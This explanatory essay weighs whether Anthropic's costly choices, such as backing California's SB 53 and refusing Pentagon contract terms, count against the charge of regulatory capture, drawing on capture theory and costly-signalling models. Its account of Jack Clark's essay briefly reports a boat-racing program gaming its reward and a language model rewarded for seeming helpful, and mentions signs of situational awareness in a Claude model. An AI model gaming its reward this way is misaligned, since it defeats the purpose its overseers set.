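# Do Anthropic's costly choices count against the charge of regulatory capture?

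## What is Anthropic accused of, and what would capture mean here?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops and sells the Claude models. It warns that AI may become very dangerous and asks legislators for rules on the companies that build it. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Critics accuse Anthropic of using its warnings and policy work to win rules that favour it over rivals. Defenders point to choices that lost the company money or political favour, and ask why a firm seeking capture would have made them.

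Anthropic grew very quickly during this dispute. In October 2025, its chief executive put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months earlier (Amodei, 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*). That December, its head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that it was the fourth-most valuable private company in the world (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). This growth matters to the charge because a rule that burdens small developers more than large ones suits a company better as it grows.

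### The exchange of October 2025

The best-known form of the charge began with an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark 2025), published on 13 October 2025, is the text of a talk he gave at a conference in Berkeley. Clark compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and finds, when the light goes on, that they are alive. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said he was "deeply afraid".

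Clark argued from an example that he and Amodei had described at OpenAI in 2016. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game scored more by circling through the same high-score barrel, hitting walls and catching fire, than it could by finishing the race. Clark argued that a language model rewarded for seeming helpful poses the same problem, and that AI tools had begun to write parts of their own successors. His proposals were mild compared with his imagery. He said the public should force AI companies to share economic data, to monitor their platforms for harm to mental health and to children, and to publish details about misaligned systems. He also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan.

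David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, answered on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". The first claim is about purpose and needs different evidence from the second, which is about consequences.

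The background was SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed at the end of September. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back it. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using one state to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed the California bill only because Congress had not acted, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared the bill's disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine.

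Amodei replied at length on 21 October, without naming Sacks. Much of his statement lists points of agreement with the administration. He wrote that SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also wrote that Anthropic preferred a single national standard to separate state laws. According to him, the company had opposed only one provision of the administration's main legislative package, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1.

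Nearly everyone in the dispute had a stake in it. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a venture capital firm that has invested in the company. Elon Musk, who agreed with Sacks, ran a competing lab. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* said the capture argument would be more compelling from someone other than Sacks and Musk, who had found a more direct way to shape AI policy by working for the president. That is a fair criticism of the two men, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

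The exemption is a fairly direct answer to the complaint about startups, at least for SB 53. The word "principally" is also hard to defend. Dickinson (2026) is critical of new technology laws, yet in *Law Proofing the Future* he cites a count of 1,000 AI-related bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025. One company can hardly have been the main source of those bills, though Anthropic did want SB 53 and helped shape it. The exchange settles very little about Anthropic's motives. Sacks offered no evidence of what its leaders intended, and a company with entirely selfish intentions could have published the same statement Amodei did.

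### What counts as capture

The modern theory of capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on the article, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have associated it with him ever since.

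Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. An industry can seek four things from that power: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. Established firms tend to prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who will share them. Stigler noted that the US airline regulator had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the regulator's creation in 1938.

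Stigler also described how one industry used rules against another. In the early 1930s railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so trucks threatened the railways less), and where more of the roads had good surfaces. Together, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler's equation therefore included an ordinary public purpose, protecting weak roads from heavy trucks, as well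 as the railways' interest.

Later writers disagree on how broadly to define capture. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006), quoted by Dickinson, defines it broadly as the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Under the broad definition, Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts as capture if it has any influence, but so does lobbying by every company that opposed the bill. The broad definition is therefore of little use for distinguishing Anthropic's support from its opponents' lobbying.

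The strictest standard comes from two Harvard scholars. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the term for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
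- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Neither motive nor benefit alone meets this test. Stigler held that we should infer a law's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss object that almost any regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will always find some. In an example they discuss, large firms complied with a federal rule on cotton dust in the workplace and then stopped asking for changes. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that the cost of compliance was now keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law would also explain why the firms stopped asking. They concede that their standard may miss some real cases, but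 they think false alarms are far more common.

For AI, the public interest is the hardest of the three to pin down. Engstrom (2013), a legal scholar, argues that capture claims in general need some conception of what policy would have looked like had it served the public. Sacks and Clark disagree about what that policy would be. If AI is about as risky as other software, a disclosure law imposes a burden for little benefit, and a company that frightens legislators into passing it has moved policy away from the public interest. If Clark is right about the risk, the same law may be too weak, and Anthropic's ability to comply with it easily is no argument against it. Much of the argument over capture is therefore about how dangerous AI is.

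Capture can also produce too little regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture: firms get rules weakened, or left unenforced, against the public interest. They list federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, as one of its tools, and cite federal bank regulators who blocked the application of state mortgage laws in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. AI policy specialists seem to worry more about this kind of capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an interview study with 17 experts, found that they mainly feared absent or weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals over others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence. That applies to Anthropic as much as to anyone, since persuading legislators to think about catastrophic risk helps set their agenda. But the experts' concern about weak regulation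 means that opponents of state AI laws have to meet the same test as supporters.

### How a burden can pay

If Anthropic asks for rules that bind Anthropic, the simplest notion of capture does not fit. But under the theory of raising rivals' costs, a firm may back a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens competitors more. The firm gains if the business it takes from weakened rivals is worth more than its own cost of compliance.

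The advantage usually comes from size. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective costs so much that large, established firms manage it far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer, imposed costs that led many smaller banks to leave the business.

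Suppose, for illustration, that complying with SB 53 costs every covered developer $10 million a year. That is about 0.14 per cent of revenue for a company with $7 billion in revenue, and about 1.7 per cent, or roughly twelve times the share, for one with $600 million. A startup with $400 million is exempt and pays nothing. The disadvantage therefore falls on a fairly narrow band of firms just above the threshold. The cost would also be a smaller share of revenue for Google, which is much larger than Anthropic was in 2025, than it was for Anthropic. If Anthropic's aim was to use its size against competitors, SB 53 was an odd choice.

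Another route to capture does not depend on size. Dickinson argues that dominant technology firms promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that competitors with different systems or fewer resources will struggle to meet them. A law requiring labs to publish safety protocols changes little for a lab that already does so, but it forces a lab that has kept its protocols private to start publishing them. This version of the argument is more plausible in Anthropic's case, though having to publish documents is a fairly small burden for any lab.

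Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold based on the characteristics of today's most advanced models will cover many more models as the technology advances, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A revenue threshold is less prone to this problem, but a startup that succeeds will cross it.

Self-interested support for a regulation often comes alongside moral support. The economist Bruce Yandle called his account of this "Bootleggers and Baptists", after American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they closed the legal competition for a day. The Baptists supplied a respectable public reason, and politicians could please both groups with one law. R Street, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.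 Anthropic is hard to place because it employs people who hold the moral view and also has products to sell, and critics suspect it of playing both roles.

The 2009 Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the US Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes, shows the whole mechanism. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and sold about half of the cigarettes smoked in the United States, supported the law. Its main competitors, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed it, and opponents nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Public health groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids played the Baptists' role by pushing for it.

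The law burdened Philip Morris. It charged manufacturers fees to pay for their own regulation, required larger health warnings, restricted marketing, and banned descriptions such as "light", which appeared on some of the company's big sellers. But as the leading firm, Philip Morris had reason to expect a gain relative to its competitors. Limits on advertising hurt a challenger more than a brand smokers already know. New products needed the regulator's permission, while those on the market by February 2007 could stay. Philip Morris could accept a market that was smaller or more expensive to operate in if its position there became more secure.

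So a company can accept real burdens from a rule and still want it for selfish reasons. The Philip Morris case does not prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because a law that health groups had sought for years may have served both the public and the company. The parallel with Anthropic is also loose. Philip Morris led its market by a wide margin and the law covered small manufacturers too, while SB 53 spares small developers and binds competitors richer than Anthropic was when it endorsed the bill.

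### Four versions of the charge

People who accuse Anthropic of capture do not all mean the same thing, and evidence against one version can leave another untouched.

Sacks's word "strategy" implies that Anthropic's leaders deliberately play up the danger of AI to obtain rules that hurt their rivals. This is a claim about both motive and effect, and Carpenter and Moss would want proof of each. Strong evidence would be a company pressing for provisions that do little for safety but impose heavy costs on competitors. The $500 million exemption is evidence against a plan to hurt startups, but weaker evidence against a plan to hurt competitors of Anthropic's own size.

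A different suspicion is that warnings about AI's dangers are product marketing, because a technology powerful enough to threaten the world must also be worth buying or investing in. 404 Media reports that many of the industry's critics see Clark's essay this way, and the essay gives them some support. Clark praises Anthropic's newly released Claude Sonnet 4.5 as excellent at coding, and in the next paragraph says that its signs of situational awareness have jumped. This suspicion is also about motive, but the motive is sales. It is not a claim of capture, because it could be true even if no law resulted and the company had no interest in regulation.

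Another version of the charge is convenient belief, in which Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, and what they believe happens to suit the company. This claim is only about effects. Dickinson makes a similar claim about California's 2018 privacy law. In his account, large firms could absorb the compliance costs more easily than small ones, and industry lobbying shaped the text, but he doesn't suggest that anyone acted in bad faith. Stigler, who looked at who gains, could call this capture, but Carpenter and Moss could not, since nobody is knowingly pushing policy away from the public interest. Because this version already grants that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, no sacrifice by the company can refute it, however large. Refuting it would take evidence about the content and results of the rules.

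The last version of the charge attributes a political motive to Anthropic's leaders. On this view they sincerely want to steer how governments handle AI, and profit is secondary or beside the point. Krishnan makes a similar complaint about safety groups. In a later post quoted by 404 Media, Sacks likewise said that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states. Carpenter and Moss allow for this kind of capture, noting that activists, too, can capture regulation if they value some good, such as safety, more than the public does. Anthropic's costly choices do little to rebut this version and may even fit it, because people who care more about policy than about revenue will give up revenue to get their way. But those who hold this view face the difficulty of explaining how such influence differs from ordinary advocacy, which every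 campaigning group in Washington practises.

### The costs that defenders cite

The defence from costs is aimed mainly at the deliberate plan, and its force depends on when a sacrifice can reveal a motive at all. Some of the costs were visible by the time of the exchange. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* noted Amodei's absence from a White House dinner for technology executives in September 2025, and relayed a report that the company had turned down requests from federal law enforcement to use its models for purposes including domestic surveillance. By December, according to Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, he was meeting officials and senators to mend relations. Defenders cite these costs:

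- Anthropic refused contract terms that the Pentagon wanted, and so put its defence business at risk.
- It turned away some surveillance work for federal law enforcement.
- It lost goodwill in a White House that both buys AI and makes policy on it.
- It opposed federal preemption of state AI laws, which the administration wanted.
- It backed SB 53 when no other major AI lab would.
- It stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, and gave up the revenue.
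- It argued for tighter export controls on advanced chips, and so quarrelled with Nvidia, the leading maker of them.

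## When does paying a cost reveal a motive?

Defenders cite Anthropic's costly choices because a selfish company could have made the same statements. Economists call statements cheap talk when any speaker could make them at no cost. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives a simple example from markets in which AI agents offer services to one another. An unreliable provider can advertise reliability for free, so customers can do no better than treat all providers alike, and no provider earns more by becoming more reliable.

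*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) begins with a speaker and a listener who both want the listener to know how a coin landed. If they share a language and trust each other, a plain statement is enough. Statements are harder to trust when the speaker could gain by misleading the listener, as Sacks alleges Anthropic could. Rosenstock argues that a company's declarations of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent, because such declarations would first have to correlate reliably with ethical behaviour.

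### How a costly signal works

A costly signal is an action that reveals something about the actor because an actor of another kind would not find it worthwhile. The standard model comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. The employer can see their education, however, and applicants can choose how much to get.

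In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers one half, counting effort and other psychic costs as well as money. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to applicants who reach a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else.

Suppose the required level of education is 1.5 units. A more productive worker pays 0.75 to reach it and keeps 1.25, which is better than earning 1 with no education. A less productive worker would pay 1.5 and keep only 0.5, so they skip the education. The employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive is therefore correct. Any level between 1 and 2 has the same effect. Below 1, everyone would get the education, and above 2 nobody would, so the employer could learn nothing from it in either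 case.

The educated workers in this example come out ahead, because they spend 0.75 and earn 1 more than they otherwise would. Education still distinguishes them, because the other group would lose by copying them. Spence adds that a student need not think of education as a signal. What an action reveals depends on who would have found it worthwhile, whether or not the actor meant to send a message.

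Spence limited his model to job applicants who enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation for honest signalling. Anthropic, however, deals with the same officials, customers and investors year after year. Its sacrifices may therefore be investments in its reputation, which makes them harder to interpret than an applicant's diploma.

The political scientist James Fearon applied the idea to governments. His *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways in which leaders can make a threat or promise credible. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that will embarrass them if they break it. In his model, leaders who send either kind of signal always follow through when challenged. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, and left the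 reason as a puzzle. Companies may also send such signals without following through.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in when the sender incurs them and in whether their size depends on what the sender does later. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) pointed out that these two distinctions allow four combinations. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

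| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | An example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes. The sender pays only for breaking the commitment | A public promise to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Building facilities to test AI systems |
| Instalment costs | Later, often over years | No | Verifying AI systems on a continuing basis |
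| Reducible costs | At once | Yes. The sender can offset the cost by following through | Investing in AI models that are easier to interpret |

Most real cases combine more than one kind of cost. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. He notes that some instalment costs are only promises to pay, which the sender could later break. Those promises need tied hands to support them.

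Quek tested how people respond to the four kinds of signal in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. High costs made all four kinds of signal more believable, but low costs did so only when they were reducible. In an earlier experiment by Quek, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way just as often without the signal as with it. Because people may not act on an informative signal, public admiration for a company's sacrifice, or indifference to it, is a poor guide to what the sacrifice reveals.

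The CSET report describes an early case in which Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released a similarly capable product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue that it could not recover later. They thought Anthropic meant to encourage responsible norms in the industry rather than win back the lost revenue through a larger market share. They were less impressed by the long account of GPT-4's risks that OpenAI published when it launched that model, because they thought the earlier release of ChatGPT, which had pushed competitors to hurry, overshadowed it. Toner sat on OpenAI's board when she made this criticism.

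The delay supports a weaker conclusion than the one CSET drew. Before ChatGPT, few people expected a chatbot to attract so many customers so quickly, so the loss Anthropic could foresee was probably much smaller than the loss it bore. A company with no special concern for safety might also have waited in order to improve its product.

The delay did not become a rule, either. In a forum discussion of a later model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commenter reports asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art. The commenter says Anthropic replied that it had no such policy and believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead of other models at its release. Anthropic did hold back a model again in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that the company judged the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for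 a broad release, and gave access only to selected partners so that they could improve their defences. In June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with added safeguards.

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price after backing down or failing to keep a promise. That definition suits a government that wants others to believe its commitments. The dispute over Anthropic is about why the company acts as it does, so the timing of a cost matters less than whether a company with other motives would have accepted it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that commercial actors may think of costs differently from governments. A company may see a cost as marketing when a government would see it as a sacrifice.

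### When a refusal pays for itself

Suppose a government offers an AI company a contract that would remove the company's limits on how its models may be used. Refusing costs the company 200 in lost business but earns it a better reputation, worth 150 in new customers, recruits and goodwill. A sincere company also places a value of 100 on keeping its limits, apart from any money they bring, while an insincere company places no such value on them. These numbers, like those in later examples, are illustrative.

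The sincere company gains 50 by refusing (150 plus 100, less 200), so it refuses. The insincere company would lose 50 by refusing, so it signs. An observer who knew these figures could tell the two apart by their choices, even though the sincere company recovered three quarters of the cost of refusing.

If the reputation is worth 250 instead, the sincere company gains 150 by refusing and the insincere one gains 50. Both refuse, so refusing doesn't reveal which company is sincere. If it is worth only 50, both sign, because even the sincere company would lose 50 by refusing.

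| Expected value of reputation | Sincere company's gain from refusing | Insincere company's gain from refusing | What the choice reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −50, so it signs | −150, so it signs | Nothing |
| 150 | +50, so it refuses | −50, so it signs | Which kind of company it is |
| 250 | +150, so it refuses | +50, so it refuses | Nothing |

With these figures, a refusal distinguishes the companies if the expected reputation is worth more than 100 and less than 200. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) states this condition more generally: the signal must cost an imitator at least as much as the imitator would gain by passing for the real thing. Anything that makes imitation cheaper therefore weakens the signal. The signal also weakens if the public rewards one company well for defying the government, because the next company considering defiance knows what it might earn,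 and its refusal is weaker evidence of sincerity.

A sincere company with a low reputation can accept terms it dislikes because refusing would do it too much harm, so a single compromise does not prove that its principles were fake.

Critics of Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon have argued that the company benefited from it. *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, published in the Washington Examiner, says the apparent loss "has quickly turned into a branding coup". *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) is more sympathetic to limits on military AI. It says companies naturally posture to win customers' confidence, and warns readers not to mistake this for service to the public. But even a large gain would not show that Anthropic refused in order to get it.

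The profit or loss from a refusal is not reliable evidence of motive, because companies choose before they know the result. Suppose that refusing to sign costs a company 200 and is equally likely to bring it 250 or 50 in reputation. The average gain is 150, so an insincere company that judges by averages expects to lose 50 and signs. A sincere company refuses and, by luck, gets 250. A critic who sees its profit of 50 might call the refusal a marketing exercise, but the insincere company would not have taken the same gamble. The critic could also make the opposite mistake. If a company refuses because it confidently expects 250 and receives only 50, it loses 150, and its failed investment looks like a sacrifice.

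A repaid cost can therefore still be a signal. What matters is whether an insincere company would have expected the same choice to pay.

That expectation has to include every benefit the company could foresee, and some are easy to miss. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) draws on work by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who divided the motives for responsible behaviour into intrinsic, material and reputational ones. Employees' intrinsic motives can give a company a material one. Suppose an insincere company employs many people who care about the limits, and keeping them from resigning is worth 60. The loss of 50 from refusing in the original example then becomes a gain of 10, and the company refuses for entirely material reasons. An observer who counted only customers would wrongly conclude that the company was sincere.

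### From payoffs to probabilities

Nobody outside a company knows these figures, and its own leaders may only guess at them. An observer can still ask how likely a refusal would be from each kind of company. Spence described employers as doing something similar: each new hire leads them to revise their earlier beliefs about what a given education says about a worker. Bayes' rule states how large the revision should be. In its odds form, it reads:

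Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability that a sincere company would refuse divided by the probability that an insincere one would.

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a company is sincere, and thinks a sincere company would refuse with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.2. If the company refuses, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3. The odds that it is sincere become 3 to 1, which raises the probability from 50 to 75 per cent.

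If an insincere company would refuse with probability 0.5, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2. The odds become 1.2 to 1, so the probability of sincerity rises only to about 55 per cent. The refusal and its cost are the same in both cases, and the result differs only because the observer's estimate of what an insincere company would do has changed.

Such estimates could come from the payoff example, where the sincere company refuses if it expects more than 100 in reputation and the insincere company refuses if it expects more than 200. An observer might think there was a 60 per cent chance that the company expected more than 100 and a 20 per cent chance that it expected more than 200. This observer would put the chance of refusal at 0.6 for a sincere company and 0.2 for an insincere one. Another observer, who thinks the publicity was obviously going to be valuable, might put the second figure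 at 0.5. Much of the disagreement about whether Anthropic's costs prove anything is about how likely an insincere company would have been to refuse.

People also start from different odds that the company is sincere. A sceptic who begins at 1 to 4, or 20 per cent, and accepts the likelihood ratio of 3 ends at 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. With the same ratio, an admirer who begins at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, ends at 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent. The sceptic can reasonably admit that the refusal counts in the company's favour and still think the company is probably insincere.

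If refusing to sign would be evidence of sincerity, signing must be evidence against it. With the first pair of estimates, a sincere company signs with probability 0.4 and an insincere one with probability 0.8. Signing therefore halves the odds that the company is sincere, and an observer who started at 50 per cent should lower that estimate to about 33 per cent. A defender who counts Anthropic's refusals in its favour should also count its compromises against it.

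### Four tests for a costly choice

These examples suggest four questions to ask about each cost in Anthropic's record. Did the company foresee it? Did the company choose it, or did someone else impose it? Can the company undo the choice? If the version of the charge being tested were true, would we expect the company to have avoided the cost?

Only an expected cost can have influenced the decision. If a company expected to lose 20 and lost 200, its choice shows that it was willing to lose 20. If it expected to lose 200 and lost nothing, its choice shows that it was willing to lose 200. The best evidence of what a company expected is what it knew at the time: the warnings it had received, the size of the contract and how the other side had treated earlier refusals. Estimates made after the event are much less useful, because people tend to think that what happened was predictable.

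The question of choice resembles a distinction that Spence took from the political scientist Robert Jervis between signals, which a job applicant can alter, and indices, which an employer can see but the applicant cannot alter. Education is a signal, and age is an index. A government penalty is not the company's own action, and a hostile official can impose one whether or not the company is sincere. But the company may have chosen the conduct that provoked the penalty. If it knew that a penalty was likely and went ahead, it chose to accept that risk. If the penalty came as a surprise, it is better evidence about the government than about the company.

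A company's choice can be informative even if the company did not intend it as a signal. Rosenstock observes that every visible action by an AI company is open to interpretation, and that observers are mistaken when they assume that what a signal conveys is what its sender meant to convey. A quiet decision that became public by accident can be better evidence than an announced one, because an insincere company would have had less to gain from it.

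An insincere company may expect to earn more from a refusal if it can reverse it later. Take the refusal that costs 200 and brings 150 in reputation, and suppose the cost falls evenly over four years while the praise all arrives in the first. An insincere company could refuse, lose 50 in the first year, collect 150 in praise and then sign, for a gain of 100. The strategy fails only if the public punishes the reversal by more than that. If the lost trust is worth 120, the company ends up 20 worse off than if it had signed at the start. A cost paid in instalments that the company can stop paying therefore needs to be backed by tied hands, meaning a penalty large enough to make reversal unprofitable.

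How strongly a public commitment constrains a company is uncertain. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's revision of its main safety policy, argues that walking back a promise hurts a company even when the promise was never a firm commitment, but that how much it hurts depends on the circumstances. A company that expects the public to forget a promise will not be much constrained by it.

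A costly choice can also be good evidence of a company's motives at the time but poor evidence of them later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that intentions can change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want different things. Another is that a large increase in power can give a government so much more to gain that a penalty which deters it today becomes trivial. Both obstacles apply on a smaller scale to a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its willingness to give up revenue in 2022 does not guarantee that it would give up the same share of a much larger revenue now, with more investors to satisfy.

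The last question is which accusation the evidence counts against. A company that exaggerates danger to get favourable rules should be reluctant to anger the officials who make them, so a foreseeable quarrel with those officials is evidence against that version of the charge. It is much weaker evidence against the suspicion that the warnings are advertising, since a public fight can attract customers. It is no evidence against the two versions in which the leaders are sincere.

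This test also identifies accusations that no action could contradict. If a critic explains every profitable choice as greed and every unprofitable one as marketing, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and none of the company's choices can support the accusation either. Defenders can make the same mistake by treating every refusal as principle and every concession as prudence. One remedy is for people to state in advance what would change their minds. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic asks someone who works at Anthropic what evidence would lead them to leave. Critics of the company could likewise say what would lead them to withdraw the charge.

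### Why linked episodes do not add up

Defenders often present Anthropic's costs as a list, which can lead readers to treat each entry as independent evidence. The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Two independent refusals with a ratio of 3 each would move even odds to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, and seven would move them to 2,187 to 1, which is near certainty. Seven episodes of this kind should not make anyone that confident in a company's motives.

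Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the wrong answer when one episode makes another more likely. Suppose a company refuses a government contract, and the officials concerned then stop inviting its executives to meetings. Losing the invitations hurts the company, but it would probably have lost them after the refusal whether or not it was sincere. Once an observer has counted the refusal, the likelihood ratio for the lost invitations is close to 1, so the probability of sincerity stays at about 75 per cent.

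A company that has refused one contract may find it easier to refuse a second, because it has already lost the officials' goodwill and its new customers expect consistency. Suppose that after the first refusal, a sincere company would refuse again with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.75. The second refusal then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Together the two refusals bring the odds of sincerity to 3.6 to 1, or about 78 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the decisions were independent. The strength of the evidence from each later decision depends on how much more likely a sincere company was to make it than an insincere one, given everything that had already happened.

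The same problem arises when several actions come from one strategy, even if none of them caused another. If an insincere company decided early on to sell itself as the responsible AI developer, that one commercial decision could lead it to refuse a contract, support a safety law and publish warnings, all at a cost. Such actions are more independent as evidence when they carry costs in different markets, draw different opponents and appeal to different audiences, especially if an action that pleased one group of customers was likely to annoy another.

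A list of only the costs a company accepted will make almost any company look principled, so an observer also has to include the costs that Anthropic could have accepted and did not. CSET notes that signals sent together can reinforce or contradict one another, and its comparison of GPT-4's risk report with ChatGPT's launch shows how a contrary action can outweigh a deliberate signal.

### Sincerity does not settle effects

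Even conclusive proof of Anthropic's sincerity would not fully answer the charge of regulatory capture, because a rule can favour Anthropic whatever the people who lobbied for it believe. Whether it does depends on what the rule requires, whom it covers and what compliance costs each company.

Sincerity matters under Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture, but someone who follows Stigler can accept that every leader of Anthropic is sincere and still object to the rules they want. Judging rules separately from the motives behind them also protects Anthropic's proposals, because proof that the company was insincere would not make a useful safety law harmful.

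Burnat and Davidson give a worked example in which the rules change the outcome while the vendor's motive stays the same. A profit-seeking AI vendor has to meet a visible documentation standard, and decides separately how much to spend on preventing harm. Without prevention, the probability of harm is 0.6. When customers find it very hard to switch vendors and nobody has independent audit rights, the vendor meets the standard but reduces the probability only to 0.37. Making switching easier reduces the probability to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero.

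## What did refusing the Pentagon's terms cost?

The cost of refusing the Pentagon's contract terms is the best documented of those that Anthropic's defenders cite, because the refusal led to two lawsuits. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the government did not contest most of the facts she relied on.

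### From a contract to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Defence users already worked under looser rules than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They had agreed not to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

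In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed offering Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's head, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. From then on Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general policy, and other suppliers might have wanted the same exception.

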